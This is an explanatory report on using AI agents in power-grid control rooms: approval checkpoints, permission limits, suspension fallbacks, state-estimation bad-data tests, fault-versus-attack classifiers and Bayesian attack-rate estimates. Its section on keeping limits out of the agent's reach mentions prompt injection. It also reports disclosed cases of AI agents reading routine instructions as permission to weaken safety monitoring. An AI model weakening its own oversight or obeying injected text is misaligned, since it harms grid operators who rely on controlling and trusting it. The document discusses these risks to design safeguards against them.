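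The argument against giving an agent more authority is that its errors can spread just as fast. CISA and its partners warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, which covers small nuclear reactors, accepts that fully autonomous responses may be faster but says they often fail to take the context into account. In the paper's simulated plant, one agent inspects systems without changing them and another proposes remedies. Neither may modify the plant without explicit authorisation. The paper also acknowledges that operators have limited visibility and can only handle so much at once.

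Sixteen minutes is enough time for a phone call if somebody notices the intrusion early. Such a short window is mainly a reason to respond faster on the computer network, and much less a reason to switch power lines without approval. For example, a company could let software cut off contractors' remote access to the control network without asking. Staff can restore that access later, and the control room keeps its readings in the meantime. Disturbances that develop within seconds leave no time for approval, but they may also be too fast for a language model like those in Grid-Agent.

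Past blackouts support autonomy less than one might expect. In Ohio, operators had about an hour to disconnect customers but did not know they needed to. A recommendation they believed might have been enough. In Texas, ERCOT sees this kind of role for machine learning, which would give operators recommendations to help them decide faster in critical moments.

In Spain, the automatic defences were fast but unsuited to the problem, so an agent with full authority would have needed to recognise an unfamiliar kind of event as well as act quickly.

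A reasonable compromise is to require approval for slow decisions and leave fast ones to preset automatic rules. Grids already work largely this way. For example, a relay can disconnect customers when the frequency falls below a fixed value, whatever the cause, and engineers can test in advance how it responds to any frequency. An agent can still help by studying past events and proposing a better value, which people can check without time pressure.

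This compromise settles most of the dispute, but some decisions fall between the two speeds. If a line will reach its limit in ninety seconds, an operator has time to read a request but little time to check it, especially with other alarms coming in. The company can approve a few small actions in advance for such cases. For anything larger, it has to decide what the agent should do if the operator does not answer. The cautious default is for the agent to do nothing and let the relays protect the equipment, although this may mean losing the line.

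A preset rule responds to a false reading as it would to a true one, and it may be wrong for a new kind of event, as happened in Spain. Engineers can reduce the risk by using several local measurements and reviewing the rules as the grid changes, but they cannot foresee every new kind of event.

### A design with one human checkpoint

*RESILAGENT* (Kekatos, Koutidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a concept for a system that divides authority by risk, intended for grid companies that face intrusions, sabotage and extreme weather at the same time. Agents built on language models watch grid measurements, computer networks, cameras and weather warnings, and combine related anomalies into one hypothesis. A digital twin then tests possible responses and ranks them. The system carries out low-risk responses by itself, but high-impact ones must pass a plausibility check on the twin and then wait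 for an operator to confirm them. The design does not let a language model control the grid directly.

In one scenario, a national transmission company faces stolen login details, a damaged 400-kilovolt substation and a heatwave that has cut hydropower output by 40%. In the twin, losing one line overloads two parallel lines. The system proposes disconnecting some customers, starting generators and isolating part of the remote-access network.

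These proposals reach a person at a single checkpoint. The advantage is that this person sees the electrical and computer problems together. Kekatos and colleagues complain that cyber alerts never reach the dispatch desk in today's control rooms. But stopping a generator again is much easier than repairing the harm from an outage, and someone who approves all the actions at once may not weigh each one separately. One person may also lack the knowledge to judge both the generators and the network. It would be better to show each action separately at the checkpoint and ask someone qualified to judge it.

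The checkpoint also sits in the same central system as the twin and the software that coordinates the responses. A failure or intrusion there could corrupt the proposal, the test of it and the information the person relies on to approve it.

The other scenario shows why the definition of "low-risk" matters. During a storm, an agent separates a part of the distribution grid that serves a hospital and a shelter. Kekatos and colleagues mention no confirmation for this step, although it seems to be a high-impact action. People need to list the low-risk actions beforehand, because an agent that decides which actions are low-risk also decides when to ask for confirmation.

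The evidence for the design is still thin. Kekatos and colleagues tested individual parts on a laptop, using standard grid models with 14, 30 and 118 nodes. On the smallest model, the twin checked all 15 single losses in about a quarter of a second, so this check need not delay an operator on a grid of that size. Kekatos and colleagues do not claim the tests prove that the system would work at a real grid company. The tests involved no operators, which leaves open whether one checkpoint is enough.

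### Keeping the limits out of the agent's reach

An authority table only helps if the agent cannot exceed it. Like any software, the agent can malfunction. Spoofed readings can mislead it, and so can hostile instructions hidden in text it reads (prompt injection). It may also misjudge what its instructions permit. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

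A written instruction not to switch lines is a weak limit, because the agent has to interpret it. An account without permission to switch lines is safer, because the control system will reject the command whatever the agent has concluded. For redispatch, a separate program between the agent and SCADA can add up the megawatts already moved and refuse any command that would take the total beyond the permitted band. It can run alongside software that blocks physically unsafe actions. The agent must not be able to edit this program or grant itself new permissions. An intruder who takes over the agent could then do only what the agent is allowed to do, which is another reason to keep the band small.

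The agent also needs its own identity in the logs. CISA and its partners advise owners to log AI decisions under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. If an agent had been using an operator's account during the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, the operators would first have had to work out whether the strange commands came from the agent.

A separate identity also helps investigators work out whether the agent itself gave a command sent from its account. If the control system records a command from that account but the agent's decision log contains no matching decision, someone else may be using the account, or the log may be faulty. If the two records match, the agent gave the command, and investigators can ask whether a software fault, a false reading or a hostile instruction led to it. This comparison only works if the agent cannot alter either record.

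When a strange reading appears, the agent's own recent actions are among the possible causes. A sudden rise in flow on one line may result from a redispatch the agent made a minute earlier. The agent can report what it did, but it should not be the only judge of whether it caused the problem. The operator needs a way to suspend the agent that works without the agent's cooperation.

Suspending the agent requires a fallback, a simpler and proven way of running the grid. CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's output falls below a required level of performance or safety. A grid company could suspend the agent if the agent repeatedly requests actions outside its authority, or if its predicted power flows differ from measured flows by more than a set amount. Separate software should check these thresholds, since a faulty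 agent may not detect its own fault.

The company also has to plan for an agent that stops halfway through a task. If the task is to open one line and then close another, stopping between the two steps may leave the grid in a worse state than before. The fallback plan must include a list of unfinished actions, so that an operator can complete or reverse them. It also needs operators who can still work without the agent. The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose that skill, so the plan must include regular practice.

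The agent should regain control only if a person who knows why it was suspended approves. An agent that resumed work as soon as the readings looked normal could repeat the Saudi refinery's mistake of restarting too early.

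## Gathering evidence on whether a reading is true and what caused it

An agent needs no approval to read data or run simulations, so it can start collecting evidence as soon as an anomaly appears. It first has to find out whether the reading is true and then, if it isn't, why it is false. Other measurements can often show within minutes whether a reading is true, but finding out why it is false usually takes evidence from outside SCADA.

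### Checking a reading against independent sources

In the earlier example, a meter shows 110 megawatts on a line rated for 100, while the true flow is 80. The agent does not know the true flow, but it can compare the reading with several others.

The other end of the line usually has its own meter, and the two readings should agree apart from small losses. The power entering a substation must also equal the power leaving it. If the line feeds a substation whose two outgoing lines carry 50 and 30 megawatts, it should carry 80, and if its meter shows something else, at least one of the three readings is wrong. A real jump of 30 megawatts would also shift the flows on nearby lines, and a generator would have changed its output or a customer its demand.

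Where a line crosses into another company's grid, both companies normally meter it, and the neighbour's reading reaches its control room through separate equipment. A phone call is enough to compare the two readings.

A call to the site can show where an error arises. If a technician reads 80 on the meter's display while the control room sees 110, the value is changing somewhere between the two. If the display also shows 110, either the flow really is 110 or the meter is wrong, and a portable instrument can show which. Many substations have no permanent staff, so this check may take an hour or more. The caller should use a phone number the company already holds, not one that arrived with the alarm.

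These comparisons are reliable only to the extent that the sources are independent. Two meters may share a power supply, clock, software version or communications gateway, so one failure or intruder can affect both. Five matching readings that came through the same gateway deserve little more trust than one. The company can record these shared dependencies in advance, so that the agent looks for a meter that doesn't share them instead of counting how many meters agree.

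### State estimation and the residual test

State estimation makes such comparisons across the whole grid at once. In its simple linear form, the calculation starts from

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of measurements, x is the state (the unknown quantities that describe the grid), and e is the list of measurement errors. The matrix H describes how each measurement depends on the state. In a full grid model, x contains the voltages and phase angles at every node and the relationship is nonlinear, but the linear form is enough to show how the test works.

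The software chooses the estimate x̂ that fits the measurements best, giving more weight to accurate meters. With R for the expected variances of the errors, the estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z

The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the difference between each measurement and the value the estimate implies. A 5-megawatt residual may be normal for a coarse meter but alarming for a precise one, so the software normalises each residual by dividing it by its expected spread. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) gives the usual procedure. If the largest normalised residual exceeds a threshold, the software removes that measurement, recalculates the estimate and repeats the test until none exceeds the threshold.

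*Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) uses a threshold of 3 and combines the test with a check on the sum of all the squared residuals. If errors follow the normal distribution, a reading that is neither faulty nor tampered with exceeds the threshold about once in 370 times. A grid with thousands of meters would produce a few flags by chance in each run, so one flag is weak evidence that anyone has tampered with a reading.

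In the example, the state consists of the flows on the two outgoing lines, x₁ and x₂. Meter A measures x₁, meter B measures x₂, and meter C, on the incoming line, measures x₁ + x₂, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The readings are 50, 30 and 110 megawatts, and each meter has a typical error of 2 megawatts.

The best fit is 60 and 40 for the outgoing lines, which implies 100 for the incoming one. The residuals are −10, −10 and +10. Each has an expected spread of 2/√3, or about 1.15, so all three normalised residuals have a magnitude of 8.7, far above the threshold.

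The test has detected a wrong reading but cannot identify which one it is. C may be 30 too high, but A or B may equally be 30 too low. The false reading has also distorted the estimates for the two lines whose meters are working. Adding meter D, at the far end of the incoming line, makes it possible to tell which reading is wrong. D reads 80, and the best-fit estimates for the two lines change to 56 and 36.

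| Meter | Reading (MW) | Normalised residual with three meters | Normalised residual with four meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, outgoing line | 50 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| B, outgoing line | 30 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| C, incoming line, near end | 110 | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| D, incoming line, far end | 80 | none | 7.7 |

All four values exceed 3, although three of the meters are fine. This is why the software removes only the worst reading before it recalculates. Without C, the readings of 50, 30 and 80 balance exactly.

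Some estimators minimise the sum of the absolute residuals instead of their squares, so a single bad reading has less influence. According to *JuliaGrid* (2025), an open-source software package that offers this method, it removes the need for a separate bad-data test but often takes more computation. With the four readings above, the method would give 50 and 30 directly.

A large residual can also come from a wrong model. H depends on which breakers are open, so if the software has the wrong position for one of them, accurate readings will seem inconsistent. An agent should therefore confirm the breaker positions before it concludes that a meter is wrong. The test also doesn't identify the cause of a large residual. *Moving-Horizon State Estimation for Power Networks and Synchronous Generators* (2022) lists communication problems, sensor malfunctions and cyberattacks among the sources of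 large errors, and all of them can produce the same residual.

The test has a more serious limit, which researchers have known about for years. *Comprehensive security review and challenges for smart and power grids* explains that false readings can pass the test if they are consistent with one another, because a residual measures only agreement. A small residual is good evidence that no single meter is broken, but much weaker evidence that nobody has altered many readings. To guard against such tampering, the operator needs at least one source that does not pass through the same system, such as the neighbour's meter or a technician at the site.

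### Why measurements rarely reveal the cause

When a reading fails these checks, the pattern of the error may suggest the cause. *HydroJEV* (2026), a screening method for water networks, uses such patterns to distinguish three causes. In a physical fault, the readings agree with one another but a digital twin of the network cannot explain them. In a sensor fault, one instrument misreports. In a cyberattack, independent and physically related measurements contradict a reading or a reported equipment status, or a device acts against its own control logic.

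A physical fault is the easiest cause to distinguish, because the readings are true. But related measurements will contradict both a broken sensor and a spoofed one. The test cases for *HydroJEV* include deliberate look-alikes, such as a fault that stops a pump and resembles a falsified stop, and an attack that resembles a routine change of pumps.

As a control, Ma, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies*, took identical recordings and labelled one copy as a sensor fault and the other as an attack. A classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On these pairs the AUC was exactly 0.500. A more capable AI model would do no better, because identical inputs give identical outputs and only evidence from outside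 the measurements can separate such cases.

Their own classifier handles an easier problem. After detecting an abnormality, it uses nine features to decide whether the process has changed or the measurements are wrong. One clue is how far the disturbance spreads, because a real fault tends to affect connected equipment while a false reading tends to stay on its own channel. The AUC was 0.873 on a simulated chemical plant and 0.895 on a simulated wind farm. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate over the classes, was about 0.80 on both, so roughly one judgement in five was wrong.

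That classifier mainly helps determine whether a reading is true. It groups broken sensors and spoofed readings together as cases where "measurements have gone wrong". On records from real wind turbines, its ranking of cases still worked, but the cut-off it had learned from simulated examples did not. Ma and colleagues conclude that each plant must set its own cut-off and that people should review ambiguous cases.

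Computer and maintenance records can separate causes that look identical in the measurements. Most of these records also have innocent explanations that somebody needs to check:

| Record | What it can add | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Which account sent a command, and when | An operator or the agent sent it |
| Logins | Access from an unexpected place or at an odd hour | A contractor was travelling |
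| Configuration changes | A new scaling factor or setting just before the error | A technician mistyped a value |
| Software versions | A difference from the approved copy | Someone installed an update without recording it |
| Network traffic | A value that changed on its way to the control room | A gateway is converting it wrongly |
| Maintenance work | Recent work, age and past failures of the sensor | The work happened on another device |

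Some of this evidence is much stronger when the timing matches. If a meter's scaling factor changed at 14:02 and the reading jumped at 14:02, the change almost certainly caused the jump, and the next step is to ask the owner of the account that made the change about it. The Russian login in Illinois came five months before the pump failed, so timing did not link the two.

Finding no suspicious entries means little if the device keeps no log or if an intruder could have edited it. The company can make such a finding more informative by continuously copying logs to a system that nobody can alter from the control network. The agent also has to treat everything in a log as data, never as instructions, because an outsider may be able to write text into some fields.

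### Comparing the same value in three places

In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine software records with physical measurements. Their method is for distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries, which a grid company coordinates through a central application. They write that teams of analysts currently piece such evidence together by hand, which is slow.

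The method compares a measurement's value in the field record, in the network message that carried it and in the application's log. All three should match. If the field record and the message differ, something changed the value in transit. If all three show the same abnormal value, it was abnormal from the start. If the inputs look right but a later result inside the application looks wrong, something has interfered with the program.

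To find the relevant parts of the application, the software starts with the program variables that hold the suspect measurement. It traces them back to where the data entered the application and forward to the commands the application sends to equipment. In the case studies, this produced a map of 57 steps, which the software reduced to 41 by removing minor ones. An analyst then picks the paths that fit the incident. The software compares values along those paths with past normal values, and the analyst draws the conclusion.

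Ahsan and colleagues worked through five cases, using a public application and events that they had synthesised:

1. In the case of a system fault, the field record, the message and the log all contained the same abnormal value. It passed through the program as expected, and the analyst correctly concluded that the cause was a fault.
2. In the case of false data, the field record showed a magnitude of about 1.16 million, while the message and the log both showed 1.43 million. The analyst correctly concluded that someone had altered the value on the network.
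3. In the first case of memory corruption, in which an attacker changes values inside a running program, the inputs were normal but a reactive-power value inside the application was not. The analyst identified the corruption.
4. In the second such case, the attacker interfered with the calculation of active power. The inputs were consistent but somewhat unusual, which could have suggested a fault. An unexpected change later in the program led the analyst to the right answer.
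5. In the false-classification case, there was a real fault, but an attacker had also slightly altered the network message. The field record and the message no longer matched, so the analyst blamed false data and missed the fault.

In the fifth case, the analyst was right that somebody had tampered with the message but wrong to accept this as the whole explanation. On a real grid, the attacker would draw attention to the network while the damaged equipment stayed in service. An agent should therefore treat "fault" and "attack" as separate findings that can both be true, and keep looking for the other after finding one.

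In the first case, agreement between the three records shows only that nothing changed the value after the field device recorded it. Someone who tampered with the meter itself could leave the same pattern, so a technician would still have to inspect the device before the company ruled out an attack.

The five cases show that the method can work, but they don't give an error rate, and Ahsan and colleagues say that measuring one will need a much larger set of recorded events. The method requires an incident report, a sequence of events, network captures, detailed application logs and a history of normal values. Noise can produce false matches, and lost logs can hide real ones. Moderate clock errors do less harm because the method relies on the order of events, not their exact times. An analyst selects the paths and judges the results, so the method is suited to semi-automatic investigation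 after an incident and would not help an operator who has ten minutes to relieve a line.

### Weighing circumstances and test results

A company may need to judge why a sensor is wrong even when it has no network captures. In 2021, researchers published a model for this problem at Dutch floodgates, where a false water-level reading could close a gate in front of a ship or open it to a flood. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each connection. It estimates whether an attack or a technical failure is the main cause of an incorrect sensor reading.

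Five of the model's eight contributing factors make an attack more likely: easy physical access to the sensor, easy network access, software inside the sensor, missing firmware updates and no check on the integrity of its data. The other three make a technical failure more likely: poor maintenance, a lack of shielding against electromagnetic interference, and a location exposed to hazards such as severe weather, marine growth or passing vessels. The model also includes the results of tests made after the problem appears. A failure becomes more likely if the sensor works again after cleaning, and an attack becomes more likely if a redundant sensor gives the same wrong level.

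The researchers wanted real incident data, but experts in the sector told them that there had been few or no attacks and that the existing records were too sensitive to share. The researchers used the experts' judgement instead. Five people in a workshop and nine who answered a questionnaire suggested the factors and tests, and five experts in a further workshop confirmed the structure.

Ten experts on Dutch water systems then supplied the probabilities, five in a workshop and five online. They answered plainly worded questions on a scale that paired words with numbers. Those in the workshop answered individually before they discussed their reasons, and the moderator did not push them to agree. The researchers averaged the answers, giving each expert equal weight.

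Eight yes-or-no factors have 256 combinations, too many to ask anyone about. The researchers assumed that each factor acts independently, which cut the number of questions to nine, one for each factor and one for causes that nobody had listed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unlisted causes alone give a 5% chance that an attack explains the bad reading, easy physical access gives 30%, and poor maintenance halves the result. The probability of an attack is then (1 − 0.95 × 0.70) × 0.5, or about 17%, before any test results. The next section explains how to update this figure as results come in.

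The researchers tried the model on two invented scenarios. It classified a poorly maintained sensor that recovered after cleaning as a probable failure, and a well-maintained but accessible sensor, whose redundant partner was also wrong, as a probable attack. The experts' answers should produce these results, so the results are little evidence that the model is accurate. The researchers had no floodgate or suitable testbed for a proper trial, and the probabilities apply only to one type of floodgate under one level of threat.

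A grid company could reuse the structure but would need its own experts to supply the numbers. It should be especially careful with the redundant sensor, since two sensors of the same age, or two that received the same faulty update, can also be wrong together.

### Fault-or-attack classifiers and their data

Machine-learning classifiers take their probabilities from recorded examples instead of experts. Rashid, Hira and colleagues (*Stop Early, Stay Simple*, 2026) studied which evidence such a classifier should use first and when it can stop. One of their two datasets, from a digital substation at Delft University of Technology, contains 5,838 one-second windows from 79 runs and covers normal operation, physical faults and four kinds of hostile activity. The evidence came from electrical measurements, the workload of the substation's computers, and network traffic.

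They scored the results with Macro-F1, which combines missed events and false alarms and gives every class equal weight. A perfect score is 1. Network traffic alone scored 0.867. The best method started with network traffic and added other sources only when the result was uncertain. It scored 0.928 using an average of 1.7 of the three sources. Network traffic probably did so well partly because several of the attacks in the data took place on the network. It would be less useful against someone who had tampered with a meter by hand.

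Rashid and colleagues got much worse results on the other dataset, from Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Here they tested the classifiers on whole files kept out of training, and no method scored above 0.45. Some attacks in this dataset are designed to imitate real faults, which may partly explain the low scores.

Reading evidence in a fixed order also creates a weakness. One of the researchers' learned methods saw its score on the Delft data fall from 0.77 to 0.40 when they blanked out the first source it consulted. When they added noise to the first source in the other dataset, the method read less evidence before stopping. An attacker who spoofs the first source an agent consults might therefore keep the agent from reading the source that would expose the deception. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) reports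 that a laboratory there has misled AI systems with false data in several studies. An agent should consult at least one independent source even when the first answer looks certain.

Published accuracy figures are often much higher than these. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues (2025) trained twelve classifiers on data from a simulated microgrid, and the best two reached 99.88% accuracy. The training recording lasted 22 seconds and included 17 kinds of fault and attack, each lasting half a second. They assigned individual samples to training or testing at random. Because the simulator recorded 4,800 samples a second, most test samples had near-copies in the training data.

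They then ran the classifiers on a separate six-second stream and let them abstain when unsure. Of the two best, a random forest answered only 48.7% of the time, while a neural network answered 98.8% of the time and was still almost always right. Abukhousa and colleagues conclude that accuracy on stored data does not show that a classifier is ready for the field, but their streaming test doesn't show it either, because it used only six seconds of data from the same simulated grid. *Latency-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Real-Time Cyber-Physical Attack and Fault Classification* (2026) also relied on 22 seconds of simulated microgrid data.

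Laboratory data differ from real grid data. The Mississippi and Oak Ridge testbed had only two generators, two lines and four breakers. *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 55,663 of the testbed's 78,377 samples (71%) come from attacks. In a real control room, nearly all bad readings have innocent causes, so a classifier trained on mostly attacks will raise far too many alarms. Laboratory faults are also clean and brief, while a real sensor may drift for months, and only in hot weather.

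*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 83 datasets on industrial control systems. Only 15.7% contained data from real operations, and evidence from sensors and other field devices was almost absent. Only 8.4% followed an attack from a company's office computers into its control network, so most of the datasets leave out the stage at which logins and configuration changes would be most revealing.

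Real attacks seldom yield public, labelled data for training classifiers. In February 2022 an attack on the KA-SAT satellite network disrupted remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines but, as Ma and colleagues note, it produced no public, labelled turbine data. *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (2025) reports a rare test on a working research reactor rather than in simulation.

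Classifiers also perform poorly at sites they weren't trained on. In *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026), an intrusion detector for substations had an F1 score of 0.95 on data from its original environment and 0.14 on data from another, without retraining. Part of the drop came from the two datasets recording different features. A grid company would face the same problem after replacing equipment or buying a classifier that a vendor had trained elsewhere.

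For now, a classifier is most useful for sorting cases and suggesting where to look next. The agent should send the classifier's output to the operator with the evidence behind it, and that output should never be the only reason for calling an event an attack.

### What can be known in a minute, ten minutes and a day

The times below are rough and assume the company has already connected the agent to its logs. If the grid needs relief before the checks are finished, the operator acts on the evidence available and the checks continue.

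Within one minute, the agent can work alone:

1. Look for a recent action by the agent itself, an operator's command or planned maintenance that would explain the reading.
2. Check whether the value has frozen or carries an old time stamp, and whether other readings on the same communications route changed with it.
3. Confirm the breaker positions, then compare the reading with the far end of the line, the substation balance and the residual test.

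By then the operator often knows whether the reading fits the others, and sometimes knows which meter is wrong. The cause is usually still unknown, unless the logs already contain commands that no authorized user gave.

Within ten minutes, people can add what the agent cannot see:

4. The operator calls the neighbouring control room and anyone at the site, and asks for a reading that does not pass through the company's own SCADA.
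5. The agent collects commands, logins and configuration changes for the device and for others on its route, and matches them with work orders.
6. Somebody phones the owner of any account that appears unexpectedly, while the security team looks for related alerts.

These checks will usually establish whether the reading is true and narrow the possible causes to a few. A confirmed command or configuration change that no authorised person made is strong evidence of an attack.

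Within a day, specialists can examine the equipment:

7. A technician copies the device's records before anyone restarts or replaces it, so that investigators can still use them, and then tests it with a separate instrument.
8. Engineers compare the value in the field record, the network traffic and the application log.
9. They compare the software and settings with approved copies, on this device and on others of the same type.
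10. If the evidence still fits both a fault and an attack, the company records the cause as unknown, keeps the case open and continues to check the reading against an independent source.

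## Estimating how likely an attack is

Even after a day of checks, the evidence may fit either a fault or an attack. The security team still has to decide how much effort to give the case, and the operator has to decide how far to trust other readings from the same site. Both need an estimate of how likely an attack is. An agent can do the arithmetic instantly, but people have to supply the numbers, and nobody knows the most important one well.

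### Base rates and likelihood ratios

The calculation starts from the base rate, which is how often anomalies of a given kind turn out to be attacks. Each piece of evidence then adjusts that estimate through its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence in an attack divided by the probability of seeing it in a fault. A ratio above 1 makes an attack more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely.

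Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of an attack divided by the probability of a fault:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 anomalies is an attack and the rest are faults. A detector flags 90% of attacks and 2% of faults, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.02, or 45. Out of 100,000 anomalies, the detector flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 1,998 of the 99,900 faults. Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged anomalies are attacks, so a flagged anomaly has about a 4% chance of being an attack.

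Suppose someone then finds that a meter setting changed shortly before the reading did, and no work order explains the change. If this happens in 40% of attacks and 2% of faults, the likelihood ratio is 20. The chance of an attack rises to about 47%, provided this evidence is independent of the flag.

| Starting rate | After the detector's flag | After the flag and the unexplained change |
|---|---|---|
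| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 90% |

The same two findings can therefore leave an attack improbable or very probable, depending on the starting rate.

Evidence can also lower the estimate. In the floodgate example, the chance that an attack explained a bad reading was 17%, based on invented numbers. Suppose the sensor works again after cleaning, and that this is five times as likely after a technical failure as after an attack. The odds of an attack then fall from 0.20 to 0.04, a probability of about 4%. An attack is still possible because an intruder may have stopped.

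### What the published counts show

Since 2021, US grid companies have had to report attempted break-ins to important control systems as well as successful ones. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) counts 16 reports from 2021 through 2024, with yearly totals of two, eight, three and three. All 16 were attempts that did not compromise the systems the rule protects. RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026) gives one report for 2025, the fewest in any year on record.

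Companies also report disturbances to the US Department of Energy, on a form with different thresholds. In 2024, companies in the western grid reported 4 cyber incidents and 220 physical ones, according to *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025) by WECC, which oversees that grid's reliability. Physical incidents had more than doubled from 107, largely because one company reported many more minor ones.

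Those 220 incidents include theft, vandalism and suspicious activity, and very few affected the grid. Someone who steals copper from a substation usually isn't trying to disrupt supply, so most thefts would not count as attacks in the sense used here.

For 2024, NERC received one cyber report from the West, while the Department of Energy received four. Both counts can be correct because the two reporting systems measure different things.

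The Department of Energy's *Electric Disturbance Events (OE-417) Annual Summaries* provide national tables going back to 2000. Counting the events by cause takes some work. Mabee, a critic of NERC's security regime, found 166 event types in the reports from 2010 to May 2019, many of them duplicated or related.

European figures are also hard to use. ENTSO-E publishes a yearly review of grid incidents, but sorts them by effect and severity, such as lost generation or a failure of control-room tools, not by intent. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said in 2024 that more than 200 reported cyber incidents had targeted the energy sector in 2023, over half of them in Europe. That total covers the whole sector, so it is little help in estimating how often someone falsifies a grid measurement.

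Ordinary failures are far more common than attacks. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) gives a protection misoperation rate of 6.0% for 2025, up from 4.6% in 2024. In a misoperation, protection equipment acts when it should not or fails to act when it should. Texas's 345-kilovolt lines also had 1.83 automatic outages per 100 miles, or about 400 outages on nearly 22,000 miles of line. Utility Dive reports that NERC's measure of forced outages at conventional power plants reached 9.2% in 2025, after rarely exceeding 8% in the past.

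These figures suggest that attacks are a very small share of anomalies, but dividing one count by another would not give a base rate, because a failed login counts as an attempted attack even though it changes no meter readings. A company needs to know how many strange readings appear in control rooms and what share of them someone caused on purpose, and none of these sources provides that information.

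### What the counts miss

The counts leave out attacks that companies mistook for faults, as the first investigators did at the Saudi refinery.

According to Miller's *Four Years In*, companies also interpret "attempt to compromise" differently, and some disclose only what the rules explicitly require because they fear compliance investigations or leaks. One of the three reports for 2024 covered two attempts about a month apart. NERC is revising the reporting threshold, so a future rise in reports may partly reflect the new rule.

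Small sites are another gap, because much of the reporting duty applies to systems that NERC rates as having a high or medium impact on the grid. Texas RE observes that most of the layered protections tied to those ratings now cover a much smaller share of assets than they did when NERC set the criteria more than a decade ago. Many wind and solar farms are smaller sites like those attackers damaged in Poland in 2025.

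Companies can also report a cause as unknown, and they often have to file before anyone has investigated. An older version of the Department of Energy form gives them six hours to report a cyber event that could affect the grid. Suppose 1,000 anomalies include one proven attack and 50 whose cause nobody found. The attack rate is 1 in 1,000 if none of the 50 was an attack, and about 1 in 20 if all of them were. The true rate is probably close to the lower figure, since many faults are hard to trace, but a single attack among the 50 would double it.

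### Choosing a starting rate

A company has to decide which events it is counting before it chooses an attack rate. If 1 in 1,000 of Shenzhen's 20,000 or more daily alarm signals were an attack, the city would suffer at least 20 attacks a day, so the rate for raw alarms must be far lower. A rate of 1 in 1,000 could only make sense for a much smaller group, such as false readings that remain unexplained after the first checks.

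Related anomalies should count as one event. The attack in Poland silenced more than thirty sites, and counting each site separately would make attacks look thirty times as common as they were. A telecoms failure that silences thirty sites is also one event.

The company's own maintenance records are a good place to start, even if they contain no attacks. Under the rule of three, if n independent investigations have found no attacks, the true rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. A company that has investigated 3,000 anomalies without finding an attack can therefore put the rate below 1 in 1,000. This assumes that the investigations would have found any attack. If they would have found only half of attacks, the limit doubles to 1 in 500.

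The starting rate should never be zero, even if the records show no past attacks. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could persuade the agent that an attack was under way.

### How warnings should move the rate

Past records can quickly become outdated. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a statement about attackers who use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen such attacks increase across several sectors since September. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster and more cheaply.

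The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, warned of automated campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that an FBI notice in November had already listed energy among the targets of one hacking tool.

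Neither warning gives a probability that a strange reading at one substation is an attack, so the company has to estimate it itself. If it believes that attacks on sites like its own have tripled while faults are as frequent as before, the odds that a strange reading is an attack triple too. A starting rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 3 in 1,000, and the chance that a reading flagged by the detector is an attack rises from 4% to 12%.

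Tripling the estimate may be too much for some equipment and too little for other equipment. The FBI aims its advice particularly at organisations with systems exposed to the internet, cloud services and connections to suppliers. The estimate should therefore rise more for a wind farm that its owner manages over the internet than for a meter with no outside connection. A warning about the exact model of gateway that a company uses would justify an even larger increase.

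Warnings can change the likelihood ratios as well as the base rate. The NCSC says that current AI attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, so quiet network records are some evidence against an attack that uses these tools. It expects this may change if attackers start to value stealth, which would make quiet records weaker evidence.

A match with an old address on the FBI's list of suspicious network addresses should have a lower likelihood ratio than a match with one that attackers used yesterday, because a cloud provider may since have given the old address to an innocent customer. The FBI tells organisations to check for corroborating evidence before they act on a match.

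An agent should adjust its estimate of the current attack rate less for forecasts than for observed attacks. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* is about AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure that the agency expects within two years. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase attackers' speed and scale. That phrase describes a trend, so the agent must not use it as the probability that a particular anomaly is an attack.

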